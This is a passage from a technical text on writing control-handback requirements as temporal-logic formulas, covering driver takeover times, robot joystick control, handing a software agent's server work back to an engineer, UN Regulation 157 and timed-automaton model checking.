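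Takeover times vary too much for an average to be a safe deadline. Liang and colleagues report that across 520 takeover cases in the literature, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall average of 2.72 s. In cars from four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 s to 3.10 s. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study without emergencies in which individual drivers needed between 1.9 s and 25.7 s, and the researchers urged designers to look at the whole range. If T is 10 s, the slowest driver in that study would miss the deadline by 15.7 s.

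The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car reaches a situation it can't handle. Suggested budgets in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, and experiments often use 7. A longer budget isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

It would be a mistake to give the driver the whole budget to make the first input, since the driver then has to do something useful with the controls. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the suggested budgets of ten studies. On average, drivers took 2.65 s to respond and had 6.00 s left, which the review calls the *takeover buffer*. Suppose that a car will reach a closed lane 10 s after the request. With a 6-second buffer, the deadline for the first input is 4 s:

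G(request → F_[0,4] input)

The 6 seconds are a rough guide. Eight of the ten studies suggested a budget at least as long as the longest one they tested, so they couldn't show whether a longer budget would have been better. One study that suggested 15 s also raises the average considerably. Another study in the review tested buffers directly and found that 4 s was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen rate, which would give the driver until 6 s to respond.

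### After the first input

The period after the first input is harder to express as an atom. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went but no agreed criterion. Some indicators conflict. For example, braking hard keeps a car further from a collision but makes the takeover less comfortable.

In Wang and Zhou's data, 2,031 cars were still closing in on the car ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts took more than 2.1 s to resolve, and about a quarter took more than 5 s. A flag reading "person" is therefore poor evidence that the person has dealt with the situation. The data don't show that the handback caused the danger, since many drivers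 probably took over because the gap was already shrinking.

Drivers can take much longer to steer steadily. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a driving simulator, either on a fixed schedule or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both conditions, the 37 drivers they analysed took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. If *returned* required fully stable steering, an ordinary driver would miss a 10-second deadline even if they took the wheel immediately. That atom is too strict for most purposes, because a driver who still weaves a little can brake for an obstacle. A designer could instead require the car to stay within its lane for 3 seconds with the driver steering: F_[0,10] G_[0,3](returned ∧ in_lane).

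Even this formula describes only the result, and a good result can occur when nobody has taken control. A gap can stop closing because the car ahead speeds up, and a car on a straight road can stay in its lane for 3 seconds with nobody steering.

### Being able to control the robot

Suppose the supervisor holds the joystick forward and the robot drives straight ahead. In one run the joystick works, and in another its cable is loose but the robot's planner happens to drive straight ahead at the same speed. If the trace records the flag, the joystick's position and the robot's movement, the two traces are identical, so every MTL or STL formula has the same truth value on both. The supervisor has control only in the first run, where pushing the joystick left would have turned the robot left, but the traces don't show this because nobody pushed it left.

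"The person can control the robot" is a statement about what would happen under other inputs, but LTL, MTL and STL evaluate one run at a time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, point out that LTL can't express statements about what is possible, because a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do. Their logic, ATL, treats a system as a game between several players. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other players do. One of their examples is a processor that must always be able to access a memory cell, even when the other processors don't cooperate. Similarly, a robot hasn't given the supervisor control if its planner can ignore the joystick.

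*On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) uses a version of ATL with time limits. In the notation used here, ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F_[0,2] halted means that the person can make the robot halt within 2 seconds, whatever its software does. The handback requirement becomes

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(request → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F_[0,10] ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F_[0,2] halted)

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty group, which has no choices to make, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every run". Within 10 seconds after every request, the robot must reach a moment when the person has the power to halt it within 2 more seconds, whether or not they use that power.

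A log isn't enough to check this formula, because we need a model of everything the person and the software could do. Even if a strategy exists, the person may not be able to find it. Suppose that pulling the joystick back brakes the robot in one mode and reverses it in another, and that a button brakes it only in the second mode. Some input stops the robot in each mode, but a supervisor who can't see the mode doesn't know which input to use. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) notes that one published semantics in effect assumes that players know the current state perfectly. Under that assumption, this supervisor would count as able to stop the robot. Alur and colleagues also consider players who see only part of the state. No algorithm can check ATL formulas for such players in general, although one exists for a special case.

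Since a log can't show an ability directly, we have to look for events that are good evidence of one:

- **An obeyed test input.** The console picks a direction at random, the supervisor nudges the joystick that way, and the robot must follow within half a second: F_[0,10](returned ∧ test ∧ F_(0,0.5] obeyed). With four directions, a robot that ignores the joystick and moves in a random direction passes one test in four, but only one pair of tests in sixteen.
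- **A lockout of machine commands.** A switch cuts the connection between the planner and the motors, and a sensor on the switch confirms that it is open.

A test input shows that the joystick works at that moment, but the planner may interfere a second later unless it is locked out. Since a lockout doesn't show that the joystick works, we need both for good evidence that the supervisor can steer and the planner can't. We would still need to test the brakes separately and check that the camera picture is live.

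### Who is in control during and after the handback?

A deadline for *returned* says nothing about what the machine does in the meantime or afterwards. Let *machine* be true while the planner is connected to the motors, let *command* be true whenever a movement command from the planner reaches them, and let *reengage* be the supervisor's instruction that the robot should drive itself again. A handback needs at least these three companions:

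- Never both in control: G ¬(returned ∧ machine)
- Never neither, unless the robot is at rest: G(returned ∨ machine ∨ halted)
- No machine command after the handback: G(↑returned → (¬command W reengage))

The third formula uses the weak until because the supervisor may never give control back.

If *returned* and *machine* are the two values of a single authority flag, the first two formulas are true by definition and reveal nothing about the motors. They become useful when the atoms come from separate sources, such as the joystick's connection and the planner's. But two physical connections rarely switch at the same instant, so one of the formulas will usually fail briefly. The designer has to choose between a short overlap and a short gap. To allow a gap of up to 0.2 s, we replace the second formula with

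G F_[0,0.2](returned ∨ machine ∨ halted)

If nobody is steering for 200 ms during the handover, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 40 cm in that time. Overlapping the two periods of control avoids this gap, but the robot may then receive contradictory commands.

The third formula may forbid too much. Wang and Zhou argue that their findings justify examining whether drivers need collision-avoidance support after a takeover. If the robot has an automatic emergency brake, the designer should leave braking out of *command*, or an automatic emergency stop will violate the formula.

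Trace D, where the flag reads "person" only from 6 s to 7 s, satisfies the halt-or-return formula. Requiring the person to keep authority changes the verdict:

G(request → F_[0,10](returned ∧ (returned W reengage)))

On trace D, *returned* becomes false after 7 s. If the supervisor didn't re-engage the robot, no moment in the window satisfies the part in brackets, and the formula is false. If the supervisor pressed "re-engage" at 7 s, the formula is true, because the supervisor gave up control deliberately. Without the extra *returned* at the start, a press of "re-engage" within the 10 seconds would satisfy the formula even if control was never handed back.

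Trace D could occur in practice, since ISO describes automated steering systems that may resume by themselves once the driver stops moving the wheel. Such a system violates the formula unless we count letting the wheel rest as an instruction to re-engage. The same rule would be a bad choice for a joystick, because a supervisor might let go of it just to pick up a phone.

### Handing back a software agent's work

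The software agent that maintains a company's servers has no joystick. Suppose that it is moving a customer database to a new server when an engineer asks to take over. Three conditions could make up *returned*, and each can be true while the engineer still lacks control:

| Condition | Evidence | How the engineer can still lack control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer has write permission | The identity service's log | The engineer has no write permission either, or a job that the agent scheduled runs under another account |
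| The engineer has the agent's current state and its list of pending tasks | The log of the system that received them | The list omits a task, or the agent changed something after writing it |
| The engineer has acknowledged the handback | A signed entry from the engineer's console | The engineer clicked "accept" without reading the list |

Requiring all three conditions together removes some of these cases. If the scheduled job appears in the list of pending tasks, for example, the engineer can cancel it. But all three conditions can be true while the engineer has no write permission, and then nobody can finish moving the database. A test input works here too, if the engineer changes a harmless setting and checks a few seconds later that the change is still there. This shows that the engineer can write to that server and that nothing has overwritten the change so far.

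The order of events matters as well. Suppose that the agent sends its state at 3 s, copies another thousand customer records at 4 s, and loses write permission at 5 s. By 5 s the agent has lost its permission and the engineer has received a state, but that state is missing a thousand records. The agent should therefore lose permission to change the database first and record its state afterwards. It will still need to read the database and to write its report somewhere else. If *snapshot* is the event of recording the state, the formula is

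G(request → F_[0,10](revoked ∧ snapshot ∧ F_[0,5] delivered))

This allows up to 15 s in total. *revoked* must mean that the database already rejects the agent's writes, because otherwise the agent could use an old access token to change the data and make the snapshot out of date. Other programs can change the database too, so the snapshot should include the version of the data it describes.

The acknowledgement needs a separate deadline because its timing depends on how long the engineer takes to read. A short deadline encourages clicking without reading. The console can ask the engineer to choose what happens to each pending task, which is better evidence that the engineer has read than a click on a single "accept" button, although someone in a hurry can still choose "continue" every time.

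The companion formulas also apply here, but the risks differ. The agent and the engineer can overwrite each other's changes if both have write permission, whereas a few seconds in which neither has it usually does less harm than it would on a moving robot, because the servers keep running. The agent should therefore lose its permission before the engineer gains it. A gap in responsibility for a pending task can last much longer. If the agent was due to restart a backup at 2 a.m. and the task is missing from the list, the backup won't run, even if both permissions are correct all night. "Never neither" therefore has to hold for each task as well as for the database, so that either the agent or a named person is responsible for the task at every moment until it is finished or cancelled.

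## How does an existing handback rule read as formulas?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a numerical handback rule. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a standstill unless the driver takes over first.

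Here the request goes from the machine to the person, the opposite direction from a stop button. The paragraph numbers below refer to the "01 series of amendments", the version in force since 4 January 2023. Its main terms become these atoms:

- *demand* is true while a transition demand is in progress, so ↑demand is the request.
- *mrm* is true during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so ↑mrm is its start.
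- *off* is true while the lane keeping system is deactivated.
- *still* is true while the car is at a standstill. The regulation gives no speed for this, so the engineer has to choose a threshold, as for the robot.

### Four seconds at the latest, ten at the earliest

Under paragraph 5.4.3.2, the system must escalate the demand at the latest 4 s after it starts. Paragraph 6.4.1 adds that the escalation must last until the demand ends. With the weak until, this is

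G(↑demand → F_[0,4](escalated W ¬demand))

If the driver takes over at 2 s, the demand ends and the formula is true without any escalation. This property was a weakness in the robot's formula for staying halted until release, but we want it here because a driver who has taken over doesn't need a louder warning.

By 4 s, the warning must also include something the driver can feel, unless the car is at a standstill. This part may be intermittent, so if it is a vibrating seat, the atom has to mean "the vibration warning is running", because "the seat is vibrating now" would be false between pulses.

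The next number is easy to misread. If the driver doesn't deactivate the system, paragraph 5.4.4.1 requires the manoeuvre to start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". Someone skimming the text for a deadline might take this as "within 10 seconds". The two readings are different formulas:

- Earliest: G(↑demand → G_[0,10) ¬↑mrm)
- Deadline: G(↑demand → F_[0,10](off ∨ ↑mrm))

The round bracket in the first formula allows a start at exactly 10 s. The paragraph also requires that the manoeuvre does start if the driver never responds, which adds a third formula:

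- Eventual start: G(↑demand → F(off ∨ ↑mrm))

| What happens after a demand at 0 s | Earliest | Eventual start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over at 7 s | True | True | True |
| No response, manoeuvre starts at 6 s | False | True | True |
| No response, manoeuvre starts at 12 s | True | True | False |
| No response, manoeuvre starts at 300 s | True | True | False |
| No response, manoeuvre never starts | True | False | False |

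The run that starts the manoeuvre at 12 s complies with the paragraph but violates the deadline formula. The run that starts at 6 s satisfies the formula but violates the paragraph. If the driver doesn't respond, the earliest and deadline formulas are both true only when the manoeuvre starts at exactly 10 s. A monitor that checks the deadline formula would therefore raise an alarm on almost every compliant car with an unresponsive driver, and approve cars that start the manoeuvre too soon.

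The word "earliest" is deliberate. The regulation uses "latest" for the 4 s escalation and for a demand that must follow a 15 s warning. A minimum wait also makes sense as protection for slow drivers, since some drivers in the takeover studies described earlier needed far more than 10 s.

The staged formula (f) for the robot has the same two outcomes, but both of its times are upper limits. The "leads to first" pattern is closer to the regulation:

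G(↑demand → ((¬↑mrm U off) ∨ (¬↑mrm U_[10,∞) ↑mrm)))

Either the driver takes over before any manoeuvre starts, or the first manoeuvre starts after at least 10 s. A drafter could add an upper limit of 15 s by replacing ∞ with 15.

### Is there an upper limit anywhere else?

Paragraph 5.1.5 sets no deadline for the manoeuvre, although it appears to. It requires the manoeuvre if the driver fails to resume control "during the transition phase", which the regulation defines as the duration of the demand. Under paragraph 5.4.4, the demand ends only when the system is deactivated or the manoeuvre has started. If the driver does not respond, the phase therefore lasts until the manoeuvre starts, whenever that is.

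The test annexes don't set a time limit either. Annex 5, on track tests, lists the start of a manoeuvre after a demand among the things to check, but gives no time for it. Annex 5 and Annex 6, which covers tests on public roads, both take their pass and fail criteria solely from paragraphs 5 to 7 of the main text, so they can't be stricter than those paragraphs. If a tester issues a demand, sits still for a minute and sees no manoeuvre, the recording doesn't violate the eventual-start formula, because that formula is a liveness property.

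An upper limit can come from the manufacturer instead. Annex 4, on the safety audit, requires the manufacturer to describe the system's control strategies, and the test results must match the description. If the documents for one model put the start at 12 s, the approval authority can test

G(↑demand → F_[0,12](off ∨ ↑mrm))

on that model. Another model may have another number.

A manufacturer who proposed 300 s would probably have trouble getting approval. At 130 km/h the car would travel almost 11 km with an unresponsive driver, and paragraph 5.1.1 requires the system to be free of unreasonable risks. That is a good argument against 300 s, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether 20 s is acceptable.

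### Severe failures

Paragraph 5.4.4.1.1 allows the manoeuvre to start immediately after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. Examples of vehicle failures are a loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. With *severe* true while such a failure is present, the earliest formula becomes

G(↑demand → G_[0,10)(↑mrm → severe))

This still begins with a demand, so it is true of a car that starts the manoeuvre without having issued one. To exclude that, we can look back from the start of the manoeuvre. Let H_(0,10] φ mean that φ was true throughout the past 10 seconds, not counting the present moment. It is the past-time counterpart of G. Then

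G((↑mrm ∧ ¬severe) → H_(0,10] demand)

requires every ordinary manoeuvre to follow 10 seconds of uninterrupted demand.

The formula has no operator for the word "may" in the exception. MTL formulas express what must happen, so a permission appears only as a case that the requirement doesn't cover. After a severe failure, a car satisfies the formula whether it starts to stop immediately or waits 10 s.

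How much the exception allows depends on how *severe* is grounded. Manufacturers declare which failures lead to an immediate manoeuvre, within some limits set by a definition. For example, the failure of a single sensor counts only if something else also affects safe operation. The atom should come from the car's fault diagnosis, because if it came from a flag that the software sets whenever it starts a manoeuvre early, the formula would be true of every run.

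### How soon does the car stand still?

The 10 s limit applies to the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre, and a car can stop without one, so G(↑demand → G_[0,10) ¬still) would be a wrong translation. During the transition phase the system keeps driving, but it may slow down, and under paragraph 5.4.3 it may stop if the situation requires it. A car that stops behind a queue of traffic 4 s after the demand would violate the formula without breaking any rule.

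On a clear road, the times can be worked out. Paragraph 5.5.2 tells the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. Suppose that the car keeps its speed for 10 s and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s²:

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the manoeuvre | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking time | 4.2 s | 9.0 s |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
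| Time from demand to standstill | 14.2 s | 19.0 s |
| Distance from demand to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The original version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. At the present limit, a vehicle travels more than twice as far during the wait and almost five times as far while braking.

A car that slows down during the wait stops sooner. If it slows steadily from 130 to 80 km/h over the 10 s, it stops 15.6 s after the demand, having travelled 353 m.

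The 19 s isn't a deadline. Like the 10 s, the 4 m/s² limits how soon the car may stop, and no paragraph sets a minimum deceleration for the manoeuvre. Braking at 0.5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 72 s and 1.3 km. There is a reason to leave some freedom here, because the car should stop in the place that carries the least risk. That may be the hard shoulder, and a lane change towards it normally can't start in the first 3 s of the manoeuvre. So the requirement to reach a standstill, in paragraph 5.5.1, has no time bound either:

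G(↑mrm → F(still ∨ off))

Nor is 19 s an exact minimum for a car that holds its speed. The 4 m/s² is an aim, and it applies to the deceleration that the system commands, which can differ from what the car achieves. The system may also exceed it for "very short durations", such as a jolt of the brakes to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. If h is the longest jolt we are willing to accept, we can write

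G((mrm ∧ ¬severe) → F_[0,h](commanded deceleration ≤ 4))

A command above 4 m/s² that lasts longer than h makes this false. The regulation gives no value for h, so someone has to choose one.

The rule for what happens after the stop is stricter. The system must deactivate at the end of the manoeuvre, and under paragraph 5.5.4 the car must not move away without manual input:

G((mrm ∧ ↑still) → (still W manual))

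This rules out the behaviour on trace B, where the robot stops for a second and drives off. The driver also can't switch the system back on without a new engine start.

### When must the demand come?

For a *planned event*, such as the motorway exit at the end of the route, paragraph 5.4.2.1 requires the system to issue the demand early enough that, if the driver doesn't take over, the manoeuvre would bring the car to a standstill before the event.

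Let *event* be true when the car reaches the exit. The obvious formula is

G ¬(event ∧ ¬off)

which means that the car never reaches the exit with the system still driving. Suppose, though, that the system issues the demand 100 m before the exit at 130 km/h and an alert driver takes over 2 s later, with less than a second to spare. The formula is true, but the demand came far too late. The paragraph is about what *would* have happened without a response, and the trace doesn't contain that. The same difficulty arose with the supervisor's joystick.

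In this case we can calculate the missing part. Let D be the distance to the event in metres, v the speed in m/s and w the number of seconds that the system waits before it starts the manoeuvre. A car that keeps its speed during the wait and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs wv + v²/8 metres, so we require

G((↑demand ∧ planned) → D > wv + v²/8)

With w = 10 at 130 km/h, the demand must come more than 524 m before the exit, about 14.5 s before the car would get there at constant speed. With w = 15, the distance rises to 705 m, so the formula allows a longer wait only if the demand comes earlier. If the car slows down during the wait, the formula is too strict and needs another expression on its right-hand side.

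We still need the first formula alongside this one, since a car that never issues a demand satisfies the second vacuously.

Planned events also give us an upper limit on the start of the manoeuvre. If the demand comes 1,000 m before the exit, the car needs the last 163 m for braking, so it must start the manoeuvre within the first 837 m, or 23.2 s at 130 km/h. In general the latest start is

T = (D − v²/8)/v

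seconds after the demand. Like the emergency vehicle's deadline at the traffic light, this T changes with every request, so the program that issues the demand would have to log it. As the distance at the demand shrinks towards 524 m, T falls towards 10 s, until the earliest and the latest permitted starts coincide.

*Unplanned events*, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, involve no such calculation. The system must issue the demand "upon detection", which is G(↑detected → demand) with no delay. Software takes some milliseconds to respond, so a usable formula needs a small tolerance, which the regulation doesn't specify.

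The event may also be much less than 10 s away. At 130 km/h the sensors must have a range of at least 150 m, which the car covers in 4.2 s. If a blocked lane first appears at that range, the car can't wait for the driver. Braking at 4 m/s² isn't enough either, since stopping takes 163 m. The regulation covers this case outside the handback rule, by requiring the system to stop for a blocked lane as part of its normal driving. At 5 m/s², the deceleration on which the required range is based, the car stops in 130 m.

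A demand can also result from the driver's condition. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 s. It must then give a warning at once, and issue a demand if the warning has continued for 15 s. If a driver loses consciousness and the last signs of availability date from that moment, the system may react immediately, but the demand can come as late as 45 s afterwards. An ordinary manoeuvre then can't start before 55 s, by which time a car at 130 km/h has travelled 2 km.

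The rule for adding deadlines works for the first two steps, because 30 s and 15 s are both upper limits. It doesn't work for the third, because 10 s is a lower limit, so the sum gives no time by which the car must have started to stop.

### When has the driver taken over?

The atom *off* isn't enough for *returned*. The system also deactivates at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, when the driver may be unconscious. For control to count as returned, the driver must have caused the deactivation. During a demand, the driver can do this in four ways:

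| What the driver does | Hands on the steering wheel? | Must the system confirm attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off switch (6.2.4) | The driver must be in control of the steering | No |
| Steers hard enough to override the system (6.2.5.1) | Yes | No, but attention affects how hard |
| Brakes or accelerates enough to override the system (6.2.5.1) | Yes | No |
| Takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand (6.2.5.2) | Yes | Yes |

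Paragraph 6.3.1.1 lists three signs of attention, any one of which is enough: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or head movement directed mainly at the driving task.

A driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone therefore doesn't get control. If the same driver also brakes hard enough while still reading, the system must give up control. So control can be *returned*, in the regulation's sense, to a driver who isn't attentive. A driver who brakes without touching the wheel overrides the system's control of the speed, which triggers a transition demand but doesn't deactivate the system.

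For the formulas, let *override* cover steering, braking and accelerating, and let *finished* be true when a manoeuvre has just ended in a standstill. We then need implications in both directions:

- The system deactivates only for a permitted reason: G(↑off → (finished ∨ (hold ∧ (switch ∨ override ∨ attentive))))
- The system must deactivate when the driver overrides it: G((hold ∧ override) → off)

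Under the first formula, the system must not hand control to someone who isn't ready, and under the second, it must not keep control against the driver's will. Both need exceptions. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may use a different strategy. The system may also delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed, and it may suppress an input that would cause a collision.

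The formula above allows the off switch to deactivate the system during a demand, which seems the better reading of the rule. Read alone, paragraph 6.2.5.2 excludes the switch, because it states that during a demand the system "shall only be deactivated" by an override or by an attentive driver taking hold of the wheel. But paragraph 5.4.4.1 counts the switch as a response to a demand, and paragraph 6.2.5 introduces its list as an addition to the switch.

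The phrase "as a response to the transition demand" also needs interpretation, because a log can show that the driver took hold of the wheel after the demand, but not why. If we require the change ↑hold after the demand, a driver whose hands were already on the wheel has to let go and grip it again, or steer, brake or use the switch. Requiring only the state *hold* avoids this, but it also accepts a grip that had nothing to do with the demand. The check on attention makes that less of a worry.

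After the handback, paragraph 6.2.6 forbids the car from switching automatically to another function that keeps steering it or controlling its speed. This is the companion formula "no machine command after the handback", with the exceptions suggested for the robot. Emergency braking and stability control stay on, and the car may fade out its steering support gradually. The atom *command* must exclude all of these.

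### Checking the rule from the car's own log

Every car with such a system must carry a recorder for events between the system and the driver. It must store each demand with its cause, each deactivation by the switch or by an override, the start of each minimum risk manoeuvre and each severe failure. These records are enough to evaluate the first formula, including its exception, on a real drive. The recorder doesn't have to store the escalation of a demand or the car reaching a standstill, so one that stores only the required events can't show whether the car met the 4 s limit. The required reasons for deactivation also omit the case where the driver takes hold of the wheel and pays attention.

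The timestamps are in whole seconds and may be wrong by up to 1.0 s. If the errors in two timestamps are independent, the measured delay between a demand and a manoeuvre can be wrong by 2 s:

| Measured delay | Did the car wait at least 10 s? |
|---|---|
| 7 s or less | No |
| 8 to 11 s | Undecided |
| 12 s or more | Yes |

If the clock is off by the same amount both times, that error cancels and only the rounding to whole seconds remains. A measured delay of 9 s then proves a violation, 11 s proves compliance, and only 10 s is inconclusive. The regulation doesn't require the error to be constant, so an investigator would have to show that it was for the particular recorder.

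When several entries share a timestamp, the recorder must still show their order. Otherwise, if a driver responds within the same second as the demand, the log could show the handback before the demand.

### Later amendments and the 2026 regulation

The original version of Regulation No. 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The 01 series raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, minimum risk manoeuvres, emergency vehicles and data collection, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. For systems that operate in several countries, a 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require the approving authority to consult the other authorities at least 30 days before it grants an approval.

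On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a much broader framework that includes fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. The manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An engineer looking for T may therefore have to take it from the safety case, much as Annex 4 of the older regulation can supply an upper limit for one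 model.

The new framework also covers systems that have nobody to hand back to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on proposed guidance, separates features that may rely on a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when asked, from features that don't. Both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location after it leaves the conditions for which its manufacturer designed it. For a feature without a fallback user, *returned* drops out of the halt-or-return formula, and what remains is roughly

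G(exit → F(halted ∧ safe_location))

where *exit* marks the moment at which the vehicle leaves those conditions. Like the stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this has no time bound.

Some parts of the older rule reappear in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises changes proposed in May 2026 to the global technical regulation. The proposed changes set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and refer to gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area". To use that phrase as an atom, an engineer has to decide which gaze directions it includes, and whether it covers a glance at the instrument panel.

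## Can a deadline be proved, and who has to meet it?

To prove that no run misses a deadline, one needs a model of every run the system could produce and a way to search them all. For the plain deadline, G(request → F_[0,10] halted), the search needs only one extra clock. The result depends on the model's assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the person.

### An observer with one clock

A *timed automaton* is a state machine with a finite number of clocks, which all advance at the same rate. A transition can have a condition on the clocks, such as "x is at most 6", and can reset some of them to 0. Suppose our robot's model has three states: driving, braking and halted. After a request, the robot drives on for at most 2 s and then brakes for 3 to 6 s.

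To check the plain deadline, we run a second automaton next to this one as an observer. It has one clock, x:

| Observer's state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | A request arrives while the robot is moving | Waiting, with x reset to 0 |
| Waiting | Another request arrives | Waiting, with x unchanged |
| Waiting | The robot halts | Idle |
| Waiting | x passes 10 | Error |

For the plain deadline, one clock is enough because only the oldest open request matters. An observer that reset x at each new request would miss violations. With requests at 0 s and 8 s and a halt at 12 s, x would be only 4 s at the halt, although the first request had waited 12 s.

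Checking the formula on every run is now a *reachability* question: can the two automata together ever get to the error state? In our model they can't, since x never exceeds 8. If braking could take 9 s, the search would find a run in which the robot starts to brake at 2 s and is still moving when x passes 10. (This relies on time always advancing, as the earlier discussion of Zeno runs explained.)

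A clock has infinitely many possible values, so the search groups them into *regions*, whose members allow the same future behaviour apart from exact delays. If the model never compares clock x with anything above 10, there are 22 regions: the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10, the ten gaps between them, and everything above 10. With several clocks, a region also records which one will reach a whole number first. For example, y gets there first from x = 3.2 and y = 5.7, but x does from x = 3.7 and y = 5.2. The number of regions is finite but grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and Bouyer and colleagues report that reachability is PSPACE-complete.

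It helps to describe the *bad* runs. If we instead wrote the requirement as an arbitrary timed automaton that accepts the good runs, we would have to check that it accepts every run the system can produce, and no algorithm can do that in general.

### A ventilator and a pedestrian crossing

Lepri and colleagues built this observer into Real-Time Maude, a tool for models that timed automata can't express, such as those with queues of unlimited length. The engineer supplies the two atoms and the time bound, and the tool adds the clock and searches for a state in which the clock exceeds the bound.

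One of their models describes a ventilator that breathes for a patient during surgery. It must pause while an X-ray machine takes a picture, so that the picture doesn't blur, and then start again. The model includes message delays and clocks that drift. No pause may last more than 2 seconds:

G(pausing → F_[0,2] breathing)

In less than a second, the tool found a run in which the pause lasted 2.22 s because the ventilator's clock was slow. A clock running at nine-tenths of the correct speed stretches a 2 s pause to 2.22 s. A model with perfect clocks would not have shown this cause.

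With a bound of 2.5 s, the requirement is true, but the search never ends. The controller's clock only counts up, so there is always another state to visit. Someone watching the search can't tell whether it will eventually find a violation, so for this model the tool can refute a deadline but can't confirm one.

The search did end for a model of traffic lights at a crossing, which had to ensure that no pedestrian waits more than five minutes for a green light. The tool proved a bound of 15 time units (3 minutes 45 seconds) in under three minutes of computing, and it found a counterexample to 14. Trying different bounds this way shows how much time there is to spare, here 75 seconds. The proof covers one setting of the model's ten parameters, which include failures and emergency vehicles, so another setting needs another check.

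In the ventilator model, Real-Time Maude jumps to the next moment at which a timer runs out or a message arrives. This is safe because nothing else happens in between. The method assumes that no atom changes merely because time passes. A robot whose speed falls gradually breaks that assumption, so its model needs an explicit "robot halts" event.

### Which of the six formulas can we check?

No checking algorithm works for all of MTL, because its formulas can specify exact times. For example, G(p ↔ F_[1,1] p) requires p to be true at a moment if and only if it is true exactly one second later. Because time is continuous, p can be true at any number of separate moments within a second, so the formula can copy a list of any length from each second to the next. Further formulas can require small changes to each copy. Together, these formulas can imitate the memory of a computer running any program,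 and no algorithm can predict in general whether a program will finish.

MITL avoids the problem by forbidding exact times. The standard method translates an MITL formula into a timed automaton and then checks reachability. Since the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, the overall task is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the hardest cases need memory exponential in the size of the input.

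Bouyer, Markey and colleagues show in *On Expressiveness and Complexity in Real-time Model Checking* that MITL is more restrictive than it needs to be. Their logic, coFlat-MTL, contains all of MITL, as well as G φ for any φ whose intervals are all finite, even if some are single points. Model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for coFlat-MTL, as it is for MITL, so allowing exact times in invariants and bounded-response formulas does not raise the complexity class.

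Formula (e), "halted exactly 10 seconds after every request", shows why this is plausible. A run violates it if the robot is moving exactly 10 seconds after just one request, so a search for violations has to match only one exact delay, while a search for a satisfying run has to match one for every request. Deciding whether at least one run satisfies a given coFlat-MTL formula is still impossible in general.

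All six robot formulas are short enough to check with a hand-built observer. As in the method of Backes and colleagues, it picks one request to time, here by resetting x:

| Formula | Logic | When the observer reports an error | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Plain deadline | MITL | x passes 10 without a halt | 1 |
| (b) Safe until halted | MITL | As in (a), or the robot enters the zone before it halts | 1 |
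| (c) Halt and hold | MITL | No halt that starts by x = 10 lasts 5 s | 2 |
| (d) Halt or return | MITL | x passes 10 without a halt or a handback | 1 |
| (e) Halted at the deadline | coFlat-MTL only | The robot is moving when x = 10 | 1 |
| (f) Staged | MITL | x passes 10 without a halt, and there was no handback by x = 5 | 1 |

In (c), the second clock measures how long the robot has been halted since the request. The exponential worst case applies to long formulas. These six are short, so almost all the computation comes from the model of the robot and its surroundings.

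### Who has to act?

Suppose we check G(request → F_[0,10] returned) instead, where only a handback counts. The search soon finds a violation in which the supervisor does nothing. No change to the robot can remove this run, because the robot can't make anyone pick up the joystick. We can prove the formula only if we add an *assumption* about the supervisor. The *guarantee* is what the robot must then achieve.

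| Requirement | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Return | G(offered → F_[0,8] input) | G(request → F_[0,10] returned) |
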